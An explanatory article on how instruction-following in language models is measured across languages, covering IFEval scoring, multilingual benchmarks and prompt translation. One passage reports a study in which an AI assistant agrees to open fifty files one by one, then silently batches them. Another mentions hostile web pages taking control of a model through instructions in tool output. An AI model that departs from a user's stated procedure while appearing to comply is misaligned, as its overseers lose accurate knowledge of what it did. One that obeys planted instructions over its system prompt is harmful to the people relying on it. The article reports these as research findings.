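# Measuring instruction-following in language models across languages

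## What counts as following an instruction, and how a program checks it

Instruction following is a language model's ability to produce what a prompt asks for, in the form the prompt asks for. Developers report it alongside scores for mathematics and coding because a model that ignores a word limit, or answers in English when the user wanted Swahili, is hard to use however much it knows. Researchers usually measure it with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for deciding whether each response complies. The best-known one, IFEval, is in English. Researchers have since adapted it to dozens of other languages, and the scores differ widely. Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Marco-Bench-MIF*, tested more than twenty models in 30 languages and found accuracies of 75–85% in languages with plentiful training text, such as German and Chinese, but 50–60% in Yoruba and Nepali.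 How much of such a gap comes from the models rather than the test depends on details of the test, starting with what it counts as compliance.

### Requests and constraints

The prompt "Write a recipe for lentil soup in at most 100 words and do not use any commas" contains a request, to write a recipe, and two constraints, which are explicit conditions on the answer. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines the problem as performing a task while adhering to one or more output constraints. Terms vary between papers. IFEval calls each constraint an "instruction", so the standard score named instruction-level accuracy counts constraints.

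The split matters because judging whether the recipe is any good requires someone who cooks, while checking that it has more than 100 words only requires counting.

Before IFEval, researchers mostly relied on human readers or a judge model, a language model that grades a response to a prompt, to decide what counts as following an instruction and whether a response does so. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval to avoid the weaknesses of both methods. Human grading is slow and expensive, and a second panel may grade the same responses differently. A judge model is faster, but the reliability of its grades depends on the model used. Some instructions, such as the paper's example "write with a funny tone", also give either kind of grader no clear standard to apply.

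Later work supports the worry about judges. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of a program on prompts with several constraints each. With five constraints per prompt, the program found all of them met in 57.4% of cases and GPT-4o in 81.5%. With more constraints, the figures were 21.3% and 65.7%, so GPT-4o missed most of the decline the experiment was meant to measure. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to prefer IFEval, citing earlier research in which a "null model" that returned the same irrelevant text to every prompt reached top scores on three popular judge-graded benchmarks.

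A program that checks a constraint, such as by counting words, gives the same result every time and costs almost nothing to run. However, the test can only include constraints that such a program can check.

### How IFEval works

IFEval consists of 541 prompts. Each carries one to three constraints from a list of 25 types, and each type has its own checker, a short program that takes the response and returns true or false. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) gives the total as 834 individual constraints, which is about one and a half per prompt. Four of the types give the flavour:

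| Constraint type | What the prompt demands | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | At least, around or at most N words | Counts the words and compares the total with N |
| Keyword frequency | A given word, N times | Counts the occurrences of the word |
| JSON format | The whole output in JSON, a data format | Tries to read the response as JSON |
| End phrase | A given closing phrase, with nothing after it | Compares the end of the response with the phrase |

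Other types of instruction prohibit commas, require all lowercase letters or specify the language of the response. Zhou and colleagues chose types they thought were either easy to verify or common in real use, so the list is not a random sample of what people ask chatbots to do.

The team appended one to three randomly chosen constraints to each base request. Because this could produce contradictions, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, they used a language model to find and remove illogical combinations. They then used it to rephrase the remaining prompts, since repeating the same phrasings would have left open whether a model had learned to obey a constraint or only to recognise one way of wording it. Finally, they read and edited every prompt by hand.

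Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a ready-to-run version of the test in a collection hosted by the British government, reproduces one of the results. The prompt calls for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, in at least 300 words, with no commas and at least three highlighted section titles. One checker counts the words in the response, another looks for commas and a third counts highlighted passages, but none of them checks what the response says about Raymond.

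### Four scores from one set of responses

Suppose a test has $P$ prompts and prompt $i$ carries $n_i$ constraints. Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if the response to prompt $i$ meets its constraint $j$, and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{prompt-level accuracy}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\prod_{j=1}^{n_i}s_{ij}$$

$$\text{instruction-level accuracy}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{P}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}s_{ij}}{\sum_{i=1}^{P}n_i}$$

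The product in the first formula is 1 only when every factor is 1, so a prompt fails if the model misses even one constraint. The second formula gives the share of all constraints in the test that the model met.

Each score comes in a strict and a loose form. Strict scoring runs the checker on the response exactly as the model wrote it. This produces some silly failures. If a prompt demands the closing words "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts them in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text in markdown defeat a plain comparison of strings. Loose scoring therefore tries three clean-up operations, which remove the asterisks, the first line (often "Sure, here it is:") and the last line (often "Hope it helps."). Applying none, some or all of them gives eight versions of each response. If $c_{ij}$ is the checker, $r_i$ the response and $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_8$ the eight ways of producing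 a version, then

$$s_{ij}^{\text{strict}}=c_{ij}(r_i),\qquad s_{ij}^{\text{loose}}=\max_{t}\,c_{ij}(\tau_t(r_i))$$

One of the eight versions is the untouched response, so a loose score can never be lower than the strict one.

Here is an invented test of four prompts with eight constraints between them.

| Request | Constraints | Response | Met, strict | Met, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Recipe for lentil soup | At most 100 words | 84 words | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
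| B. Email declining an invitation | The word "museum" at least twice; end with "See you in spring." | "Museum" appears twice; the closing phrase is right but in bold | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| C. Description of a lighthouse | At least 50 words; no commas | First line "Sure, here is your description:", then 46 words without a comma | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| D. Advertisement for a bicycle | Exactly three bullet points; the word "steel"; all lowercase | Three bullet points, "steel" included, one capital letter in the second | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

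Under strict scoring, the model meets every constraint only for prompt A, so prompt-level accuracy is 1/4, or 25%. It meets five of the eight constraints overall, so instruction-level accuracy is 62.5%. Under loose scoring, prompts A, B and C all pass, which raises prompt-level accuracy to 75%. Seven of the eight constraints pass, which raises instruction-level accuracy to 87.5%.

Loose scoring works as intended on Prompt B but wrongly passes the response to Prompt C. That response has a comma in its first line, and removing the line leaves only 46 words, so no version satisfies both constraints. It passes because the loose rule checks each constraint separately and counts it as met if any version of the response meets it. Zhou and colleagues warned that loose scoring would pass some responses that break a word limit, so they offered it as a complement to the strict score.

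On real data the spread is narrower but still large enough to mislead. Zhou and colleagues' first results were:

| Model | Prompt-level strict | Prompt-level loose | Instruction-level strict | Instruction-level loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.89% | 79.30% | 83.57% | 85.37% |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.07% | 46.95% | 55.76% | 59.11% |

Across their 30 languages, Zeng and colleagues found loose scores typically 3–5 points above strict ones, and instruction-level scores 10–20 points above prompt-level ones.

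Papers differ in which of the four scores they report. *IndicIFEval* (2026), a version of the test for 14 Indic languages, reports loose scores and focuses on the prompt level. Inspect Evals computes a "final accuracy" that averages all four, and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) calls that average the standard protocol. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports an IFEval score of 82.4 for its 8-billion-parameter model, but labels it prompt-level loose in one table and strict in another. Readers therefore can't compare IFEval results from two papers without knowing which score each one reports.

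*OctoBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, calculates the share of checklist items met in each task and then averages those shares across tasks, whereas IFEval pools the constraints from all prompts before calculating the share. On the invented set, OctoBench's method gives 66.7% and IFEval's gives 62.5%, because pooling gives prompt D three times the weight of prompt A.

### Why several constraints pull the score down

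Suppose a prompt has three constraints and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of meeting all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. On such prompts, the same responses would score 90% on instruction-level accuracy and about 73% on prompt-level accuracy.

Prompt-level accuracy also magnifies differences between languages. If the same model met each constraint only 80% of the time in a second language, its prompt-level accuracy there would be 51% instead of 73%, so a 10-point gap per constraint would become a 22-point gap per prompt. And if a translator drops one of the three constraints because it makes no sense in the target language (Chinese has no capital letters), the expected score rises from 73% to 81% although the model is no better.

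The evidence for assuming that a model meets each constraint independently is mixed, but the assumption fits IFEval's first results fairly well. Raising GPT-4's strict instruction-level score to the power of 1.54, the average number of constraints per prompt, predicts a prompt-level score of 76%, and the observed score was 76.9%. The same calculation for PaLM 2 S predicts 41%, and the observed score was 43%.

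Multiplying the success rates of constraints tested alone badly mispredicts how often a model follows them all. When Harada and colleagues tried this on prompts with ten constraints, the predictions were off by 34 percentage points on average. When they instead multiplied success rates measured with all ten constraints present, the average error fell to 2 points. Each constraint is harder to follow when there are others. In the same paper's coding test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a maximum line length 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, and 2% of the time when there were five others.

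Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, directly measured whether constraints fail together, using 15 models and up to twelve constraints per prompt. The average correlation between the failures of two constraints was 0.067, where 0 means no association. At eight constraints, the models met each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. Simple multiplication would predict a rate below 0.1% for all eight (0.41 to the eighth power). Much of the mismatch is probably due to pooling models of very different ability. Over the whole test, the best model met 79.8% of constraints and the worst 15.5%, and a few strong models can supply most of the complete successes. The product rule applies to one model at a time, with constraints of known difficulty.

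*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that pass rates in multi-turn conversations fall less than multiplying the rates for individual constraints would predict. Going from one constraint to three typically cuts a model's pass rate by about two thirds, both for models that start at 16% and for those that start at 41%. If the constraints were independent, such models would keep only about 3% and 17% of their starting rates, respectively. The difference may be partly because the benchmark includes only tasks that a strong model solved at least once in eight attempts, which excludes the combinations that are hardest to satisfy.

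### Three ways of training a model to comply

Much of the research on instruction following compares scores before and after further training, and three methods recur.

Supervised finetuning (SFT) continues a model's training on prompts paired with good responses. The model learns to make each example response more probable, word by word. To teach constraints this way, a developer needs responses that meet them, written by people or another model. SFT doesn't show the model examples of what to avoid.

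Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. The older approach first trains a separate reward model to predict the preferences, then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which skips the reward model. DPO adjusts the language model to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference point. It makes the largest adjustments for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. The preferences can also come from programs rather than people. Pyatkin and colleagues used checkers to pair a response that met every constraint with one that broke at least one.

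In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name Lambert and colleagues coined, the model writes responses and a program grades them. In their setup, a response that passes gets a reward of 10 and any other gets 0, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from where it began. Training then makes rewarded responses more likely. For instruction following, the program checks whether the response follows the instruction. Lambert and colleagues created nearly 15,000 training prompts by adding constraints of the same types as IFEval's to existing prompts.

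Developers often apply SFT, DPO and RLVR in sequence. Pyatkin and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 72.8 on IFEval after SFT, 81.1 after DPO and 82.4 after RLVR. When they replaced the last stage with RLVR devoted to constraints, the score reached 92.2. But the training included all 25 constraint types in the test, and the same paper found that models score far lower on types outside those 25.

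### What the checkers leave out

Passing a check does not show that a response is a good answer. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requires the answer to include a name, a location and a year, and sets a limit of 487 words. The program checks only the word limit, so a response that named the wrong person would pass, as would a short response on an unrelated topic. Training against checkers can widen the gap between satisfying constraints and answering well. Pyatkin and colleagues observed that models trained with RLVR tend to put the constraint ahead of the request when the two conflict, as in a request for a tiramisu recipe that may not use any word twice.

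In multilingual tests, a program that checks only explicit constraints also fails to detect when a response is in the wrong language. Someone who writes in Arabic normally expects an answer in Arabic without asking for it, but a word-count checker will pass an English answer of the right length. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, treats the right language and basic coherence as preconditions, so a response that lacks either cannot count as compliant, however many explicit constraints it meets.

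A program can't check some constraints, such as a warm tone or an explanation pitched at a ten-year-old. Newer benchmarks often use programs for the constraints they can check and a judge model for the rest. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) uses programs for formatting and wording and GPT-4o-mini for meaning, and reports agreement of 0.82 between the judge and human annotators. Xu and colleagues also split their test, and found that changing the judge moved a model's score by 5–9 points but hardly changed the ranking of models.

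Some instructions concern how the model should work, and these may leave no trace in the text. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, describes an auditor who tells an AI assistant to open each of fifty files individually. The assistant agrees, then summarises all fifty with a single batched call. Across six models in their default setup, Shin found no session in which the model followed the prescribed procedure, although compliance on a different task, keeping an audit trail, was 97%. The evidence was in the log of the model's tool calls. Nine people who read only the responses failed to identify any of the 15 compliant sessions among those they saw. Shin surveyed about 75 benchmarks and concluded that none measures whether a model follows the user's procedure. This is slightly overstated, because OctoBench scores coding agents on checklists that depend on their recorded actions, but IFEval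 and its translations check only the final text.

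## Choosing a benchmark and deciding which language each part of the test uses

A test of instruction following outside English can start from an existing benchmark. Several are translations of IFEval. *Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) also turns the translated prompts into three-turn conversations, while *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) keeps them as single prompts in a set called CL-IFEval. *M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025) uses new prompts written in French, Japanese and Spanish. *MAXIFE* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 languages and adds constraints on tone and style, which need a judge model to score them. *XIFBench* (2025) also includes constraints of that kind. The table compares these five with Marco-Bench-MIF and IndicIFEval.

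| Benchmark | Languages | Size | Turns | Prompts | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-IF, He and colleagues | 8: English, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Hindi, Chinese | 4,501 conversations in all | 3 | IFEval's, extended and translated | Program |
| M-IFEval, Dussolle and colleagues | 3: French, Japanese, Spanish | 235, 172 and 115 prompts | 1 | Newly written in each language | Program |
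| CL-IFEval, Ojewale and colleagues | 6: English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Yoruba | 371 prompts per language | 1 | IFEval's, translated | Program |
| MaXIFE, Liu and colleagues | 23, from English to Quechua | 795 prompts per language | 1 | New English prompts, translated | Program and judge |
| Marco-Bench-MIF, Zeng and colleagues | 30, from English to Yoruba | 541 prompts per language | 1 | IFEval's, translated and localised | Program |
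| *XIFBench* | 6: English, Chinese, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Swahili | 558 prompts per language | 1 | Translated from English | Judge |
| *IndicIFEval* | 14 Indic languages, with English for comparison | About 800 prompts per language | 1 | Some translated from IFEval, some newly written | Program |

### Matching the benchmark to the question

Sometimes the language being tested determines which benchmark to use. Of these seven, only CL-IFEval and Marco-Bench-MIF include Yoruba, and only MaXIFE includes Zulu. Marco-Bench-MIF covers 30 languages but not Hindi.

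Comparing results across languages requires the same prompts in each language. CL-IFEval, MaXIFE, XIFBench and Marco-Bench-MIF provide these. IndicIFEval has the same prompts in each language for 321 of its translated prompts, but its newly written prompts differ between languages.

Keeping prompts parallel across languages can shrink the test. Ojewale and colleagues translated all 541 IFEval prompts with Google Translate and had at least two native speakers per language check the results. Some constraints, such as answering in capitals, don't apply to Arabic or Hindi script. The team removed those prompts from every language, which left the same 371 in all six but discarded nearly a third of the original test.

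Even with parallel prompts, two benchmarks can show very different gaps between languages for the same model. On CL-IFEval, the best and worst scores among English, French and Spanish were 26 points apart for Aya Expanse 32B, a model Cohere designed for multilingual use. On Marco-Bench-MIF, it scored 74.3% in English, 73.9% in Spanish and 72.9% in French, a spread of 1.4 points. Prompt-level scoring can double a gap, but the CL-IFEval gap is more than 18 times as large, so most of the difference probably comes from the prompts, the checkers or the way each team ran the model. CL-IFEval is the outlier, since strong models' French and Spanish scores are also close to their English ones on M-IFEval and the first turns of Multi-IF.

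Aya Expanse's scores in the three languages differed by only about 6 points on ordinary multilingual tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics. Ojewale and colleagues took the contrast with its instruction-following scores as a sign that such tests miss large weaknesses. On Marco-Bench-MIF's figures, however, the model has no such weakness in French or Spanish. Researchers should measure a language gap on a second benchmark before publishing it.

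M-IFEval, by contrast, is suited to choosing a model for users of French, Japanese or Spanish. GPT-4o scored highest of eight models on the English IFEval but ranked fifth by average score across the other three languages. The benchmark also includes constraints that exist only in one language. When told to avoid katakana, one of the scripts used in Japanese, the models complied 14.3% of the time on average. They never complied when told to use the Spanish letter ñ a set number of times. Some of these constraint types have as few as four prompts, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Because Dussolle and colleagues wrote different prompts for each language, a lower score in Japanese than in French may only mean that the Japanese prompts are harder.

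Multi-IF suits a product in which users add conditions as they go, because it is the only one of the seven benchmarks with more than one turn. In one of its conversations, the user asks for a funny advertisement for a divorce lawyer in more than 150 words, then for an exact closing phrase, and then for three keywords. He and colleagues created the later turns by picking a constraint type at random and having Llama 3.1 405B word it as a user's message. The model then checked for contradictions between turns, and people removed the conversations that had them. Llama also produced the translations, and human annotators rewrote 15% of them.

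All 14 models that He and colleagues tested got worse with each turn, partly because they broke constraints they had met earlier. The average for o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 87.7% at the first turn to 70.7% at the third. English was its seventh-best language of eight at the first turn but its best at the third, so a single-turn test would have suggested that the model had no advantage in English.

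Comparisons between Multi-IF's languages need care. English has extra conversations because the team did not translate constraints that made no sense in other languages and dropped some translated prompts as politically or religiously sensitive. The Russian prompts or checkers may also be flawed. Between the first and third turns, o1-preview lost 30 points in Russian but only about 16 in Hindi and Chinese. The Multi-IF paper points to non-Latin scripts as a source of difficulty, but that doesn't explain why Russian fell further than Hindi and Chinese, which also use them.

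### Separating the languages of instruction, source and response

In most of these tests, the whole prompt and the expected answer are in one language, but real tasks can mix languages. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, give the example of an employee who writes an instruction in Spanish, supplies an English email thread and wants a summary in Chinese. When a benchmark moves from English to Chinese, the languages of the instruction, the source material and the response all change at once, so if a model's score falls, nobody can tell which change caused it.

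Zhan and colleagues built MTM-Bench to vary the language of three parts of the test separately. Each part can be in English, Spanish or Chinese, which gives 27 combinations. Each of the 90 basic items appears in all 27, so each model is tested on 2,430 items. A third of the basic items ask what a writer really thinks when the wording is ironic or the ending reverses the opening. Another third contain several times, places or deadlines, of which only the last update is valid. The rest ask the model to describe a change, such as a new meeting room, entirely in the response language.

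Each response gets three marks, each 1 or 0: $M$ for the correct meaning, $L$ for the correct language and $C$ for meeting the explicit constraint, such as answering in one sentence. The overall score is their product:

$$\text{joint success}=M\times L\times C$$

A response must get the meaning, language and constraints right to pass, so a correct answer in the wrong language scores 0. Across 20 models, the averages were 89.3% for meaning, 90.5% for language and 88.0% for constraints, but only 74.5% for all three together. Joint success ranged from 53.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 84.0% for Qwen3-Max. Claude Haiku 4.5 got the meaning right 92.5% of the time but all three right only 67.8% of the time, mainly because it often missed the constraint.

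The next table gives average joint success with each language in each role.

| Role | English | Spanish | Chinese | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 74.4% | 75.5% | 73.7% | 1.8 points |
| Source material | 72.9% | 75.8% | 75.0% | 2.9 points |
| Response | 81.9% | 71.1% | 70.6% | 11.3 points |

The response language has by far the largest effect on scores. Resampling the test items gave a 95% interval for the range in scores of 8.3 to 15.6 points across response languages, compared with 1.2 to 4.9 across source languages and 0.6 to 3.3 across instruction languages.

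These averages show the effect of using a particular language in a role, but not the effect of mixing languages. For that, Zhan and colleagues grouped the combinations by which role differed from the others:

| Combination | Joint success |
|---|---|
| All three the same | 82.9% |
| Only the instruction differs | 79.5% |
| Only the source differs | 74.6% |
| Only the response differs | 69.4% |
| All three different | 70.5% |

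Zhan and colleagues conclude that the number of languages in a task is a poor guide to its difficulty, since tasks with three different languages are no harder than tasks with two in which only the response language differs. The source language also appears to matter more than the first table implies. Models score about 80% or more when the response is in the same language as the source, but below 75% when it isn't, whatever the language of the instruction. This is probably because a model can reuse the source's wording when the languages match but has to translate when they don't.

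The effect of the response language depends on the type of task. The gap between response languages was 16.3 points for irony and 18.0 for describing changes, but 5.2 for finding the last valid value. Many answers to the last-valid-value questions are numbers or names, and 12 of the 30 are identical in all three languages. A tester who uses only such questions will see little effect of the response language. The models' main error on the last-valid-value questions was adding an explanation when the prompt asked for the answer alone.

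Programs scored language and constraints, and a judge model scored meaning for two of the three task types. The team then audited 1,022 borderline cases and 300 routine ones by hand. They overruled 18.2% of the individual marks and 15.4% of the joint-success results in the borderline cases, and 7.3% of the individual marks in the routine ones. That 7.3% error rate is larger than the effect of the instruction or source language. Random errors mostly average out over tens of thousands of responses, but errors that are more common in one language than in another do not.

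Such errors are most likely in Spanish, because the team had native-level English and Chinese but no native or near-native Spanish speaker, and it produced the Spanish text with GPT-5.4 and Google Translate. The language rule was also strict enough to fail a Spanish or Chinese response that kept the English "Room 327". When Zhan and colleagues rescored 1,800 responses about administrative changes under a more lenient rule, joint success rose from 55.0% to 63.7% in Spanish, barely moved in Chinese (52.5% to 52.7%), and stayed at 90.3% in English. The strict treatment of stray English words therefore explains part of the Spanish penalty but almost none of the Chinese penalty. Response language still had a larger effect than source language when GPT-4.1 was the judge.

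### When the instruction language does matter

The instruction language had only a tiny effect in MTM-Bench, but English, Spanish and Chinese all have plentiful training text, so the result may not hold for languages with less. Liu and colleagues tried giving the whole prompt in English and asking for the answer in one of 22 other languages. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this barely changed the average score in languages with many resources (68.0% to 68.6%), but raised it from 31.5% to 52.7% in languages with few resources, such as Kyrgyz and Zulu. They ran the full experiment only on two models that had done well in a pilot, so the gain is probably larger than a typical model would show.

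Stronger models seem to depend less on the instruction language. *IFMTBench* (2026) uses translation tasks with instructions in seven languages, while keeping the source and target languages fixed. The relative gap in constraint-following scores between the best and worst instruction languages was 26.9% for Qwen3.5 0.8B, a very small model, and 3.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With several constraints at once, the gaps were 53.8% and 1.2%.

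Anyone testing a small model or a low-resource language should treat the instruction language as a separate variable. Writing every instruction in English would overstate how well the model works for people who write in Kyrgyz, for example. For a large recent model working in major languages, the instruction language will probably make little difference to the results.

### Responses in the wrong language

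IFEval checks the language of a response only when the prompt specifies one. *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025), which describes the training of a Finnish model, reports that 31 of the 541 prompts require a response in a language other than English. The paper's Finnish translation of the test leaves these out because the model supported only English and Finnish. The remaining 510 prompts don't test whether a model switches language when told to.

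Zeng and colleagues kept this constraint and reported it separately, averaging over strict and loose scoring:

| Model | Response in the required language | Average over all constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 38.6% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 75.6% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.4% | 75.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91.8% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.4% | 79.7% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 95.7% | 63.0% |

Overall scores are a poor guide to how well a model chooses the language. Aya Expanse 32B matched GPT-4o on this but scored 17 points lower overall. Model size is not a reliable guide either, since Gemma 2 9B beat a Llama model nearly eight times as large. Zeng and colleagues credit Aya Expanse's multilingual training, but its 8-billion-parameter version had similar aims and did worse than Gemma. If each language has about as many of these prompts as the original IFEval, one failure moves that language's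 score by about 3 points, so results pooled across languages are more useful than those for a single language.

In one example, a Chinese prompt asks for a joke in Swahili that contains the words "Thursday" and "merge". GPT-4o told a joke in Chinese and failed. Aya Expanse 32B passed with a Swahili sentence that wasn't a recognisable joke. It translates roughly as "it's a place where we stay to merge the misfortunes of Saturday and Thursday".

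*IndicIFEval* covers the opposite case, in which a prompt in an Indic language asks for an answer in English. Constraints on capital letters depend on an English answer, so the team added "Respond in English." to those prompts before translating them. Average accuracy across the models on these constraints was 28 points lower with Hindi prompts than with English ones, compared with a gap of 11 to 16 points for the other kinds of constraint. The Llama and Aya families lost more than 50 points across the Indic languages, while the Gemma family lost 8.

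Some models kept writing in the language of the prompt. Others switched to English but did not follow the rule about capitals. The 28 points include both failures, so they overstate how often models answered in the wrong language.

A strict language check can also penalise a helpful answer. When prompted in English to respond in another language, Gemma models often added translations or transliterations in brackets, which broke the constraint. They did this less when prompted in Indic languages, and so scored 11 points higher on such instructions than when prompted in English.

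It helps to record the language of every response separately from the other constraints, as MTM-Bench does. Readers can then tell whether a model answered in the wrong language or added an unwanted explanation.

### Conflicting instructions in different languages

Deployed models usually receive instructions from both a developer's system prompt, which sets the rules for the product, and the user's messages. They may also read tool outputs, such as web pages or files, that contain instructions. When these conflict, developers generally want the system prompt to override the user and the user to override any instruction in a tool output. Otherwise, a hostile web page could take control of the model.

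Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, tested whether this ordering holds when the instructions are in different languages. Their benchmark, XIH-Bench, has 78,894 items in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Chinese, with every pairing of languages for the two instructions. The conflicts concern output formats, whether to translate a passage or answer questions about it, which persona to adopt, and whether to grant access without the right code. Thirteen models took the test, and the measure was

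$$\text{hierarchy compliance rate}=\frac{\text{score with the conflicting instruction}}{\text{score without it}}$$

A rate of 100% means the lower-priority instruction did not lower the model's score. Dividing by the score without a conflict keeps a model's general weakness in a language from counting as a failure to respect priority.

English and Hindi show the largest contrast:

| Conflict | English instruction has priority over Hindi | Hindi instruction has priority over English |
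|---|---|---|
| System prompt against user | 52.4% | 41.0% |
| System prompt against tool output | 65.6% | 51.1% |
| User against tool output | 64.8% | 59.7% |

When instructions in different languages conflict, models tend to follow the English one whether or not it has priority. This helps them when the English instruction has priority and hurts them when it doesn't. In a test with a single instruction, the same tendency would appear only as a strength.

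The best language for the higher-priority instruction varies by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 71.0% when that instruction was in English and less than 60% for every other language. Qwen3-30B did best with Chinese, and Mistral-Small with German. Moon and colleagues suggest that each model does best with the languages its developer emphasised in training. That fits these cases, although they didn't test it by training models on different mixtures of languages. GPT-5 stayed above 95% in every language, so large gaps between languages aren't inevitable. The best language also depended on the task. Across six representative models, the rule about access codes held best when it was in Hindi.

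Compliance was also 3 points higher on average when the two instructions were in different languages, and 12 of the 13 models showed this pattern. Moon and colleagues hypothesise that a change of language may help a model keep the two instructions apart. A test in one language therefore doesn't predict how a multilingual product will behave. An English system prompt with users who write in Hindi is favourable for most of these models, but a Hindi system prompt in an assistant that reads English web pages is unfavourable, and its developer should test that exact combination.

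## Translating and adapting the test prompts

Most multilingual versions of IFEval start from its English prompts. These are harder to translate than ordinary text because each prompt comes with settings for its checkers. When a prompt requires the word "skyscraper" at least eight times, the checker's settings contain that word and the number 8. If the Hindi prompt uses one word for "skyscraper" and the checker's setting has another, a model that follows the prompt exactly will fail the check.

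### Which constraints survive translation

IFEval's 25 constraint types fall roughly into three groups. The shares below come from Dussolle and colleagues' count of how often each type occurs.

| Effect of translation | Constraint types | Share of IFEval's 834 constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Survives | Bullet points, highlighted sections, placeholders, JSON, a title, two alternative responses | 22% |
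| Needs adapting | Keywords, letter counts, first word, closing phrase, postscript, section labels, fixed answer options, repeating the prompt, numbers of words, sentences and paragraphs, commas, quotation marks, response language | 67% |
| Loses its meaning in some scripts | All capitals, all lowercase, number of words in capitals | 11% |

"Exactly three bullet points" is the same demand in every language, so only the sentence itself needs translating.

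Keywords need more care. One IFEval prompt requires a haiku containing both "mom" and "mother". In *IndicIFEval*, a machine translator turned both into the Hindi word माँ, so the translated prompt required the same word twice. Prompts that set a letter count need a letter from the target language's alphabet. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a company's account of building its own Russian-language model, describes a hand-translated Russian IFEval in which Cyrillic letters replace the Latin ones. A sentence count that suits an English answer may not suit an answer in another language. Instructions to start with a given word often fail because word order differs. Most Indic languages put the verb last, so a natural sentence may not be able to start with the word that starts the English one.

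Chinese, Hindi and Arabic have no capital letters, so Ojewale and colleagues dropped the prompts that required them, and *IndicIFEval* asked for answers in English instead. Whether to change these prompts has to be decided for each script. Zeng and colleagues list Greek with Chinese as a script where capitalisation doesn't apply, but Greek has capitals.

Criteria based on meaning are easier to translate. The Russian project also translated MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations that a judge model grades against written criteria. Only 44 of its 273 criteria needed changing, mostly because they required or banned an exact string.

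Ordinary instructions can break in translation too. *EuroAlpaca* (Sant, Luque and Escolano, 2026) used a language model to sort 51,760 English training examples by the treatment they needed. The model classified 54% as directly translatable, 25% as needing some part left alone, such as computer code or classification labels, and 21% as needing rewriting. One example that needed rewriting is a request for a five-letter word that begins with "d" and ends with "s". The English answer is "dress". Its Spanish translation, "vestido", meets none of these requirements, so the Spanish version needs a new answer, such as "dosis".

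### Translation errors that raise or lower scores

A bad translation can make a constraint impossible to follow. One English prompt asks the model to end with "Is there anything else I can help with?" and to write nothing after the word "with". *IndicIFEval* lists a faulty Hindi translation of this prompt that forbids any words after साथ ("with"), but the Hindi closing phrase doesn't contain that word.

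Other errors make a constraint easier to satisfy. A prompt in the same list asks the model to translate a Chinese sentence into German without using the word "heute" (today). The translator turned the Chinese sentence into Hindi and replaced "heute" with its Hindi equivalent. Any German answer now passes, because it won't contain a Hindi word.

Sometimes the translator acts on the prompt or changes the task. Given a prompt to summarise a passage in fewer than four sentences, *IndicIFEval*'s translator translated the passage into Hindi but left out the request. The Russian team had similar trouble with whole conversations, so they translated one turn at a time. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of training models for Basque, "Translate this sentence to English" became "Translate this sentence to Basque". This did little harm in training data,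 where the example still made sense as a whole, but in a test the checker would still check for English.

Since these errors can push scores either way, nobody can assume that a machine-translated test is harder than a careful one.

### How IndicIFEval translated IFEval's prompts

The team behind *IndicIFEval* designed its procedure to keep the keywords in the prompt and the checker the same:

1. They read all 541 English prompts, changed some references to suit India (the President of the USA became the Prime Minister of India), and reworded or dropped prompts that were likely to translate badly. This left 490.
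2. They translated each keyword on its own. Where two keywords came out the same, Gemini 2.5 Flash suggested a replacement.
3. They inserted the translated keywords into the English prompts.
4. They translated these mixed-language prompts in full, using Sarvam-Translate, a model built for Indian languages.
5. They restored the original keywords wherever the answer had to be in another language. A prompt that asks for German text without "Flughafen" (airport) must keep the German word.
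6. A script checked that every keyword had survived, and the team put missing ones back by hand.
7. One native speaker per language accepted or rejected each prompt and corrected badly translated keywords.

This method can mistranslate keywords because it translates each one without context. It rendered "cook" as the person rather than the activity, so the team changed the English to "cooking". The native speakers still had to correct between 5 (Malayalam and Urdu) and 61 (Sanskrit) of the 200 keyword entries.

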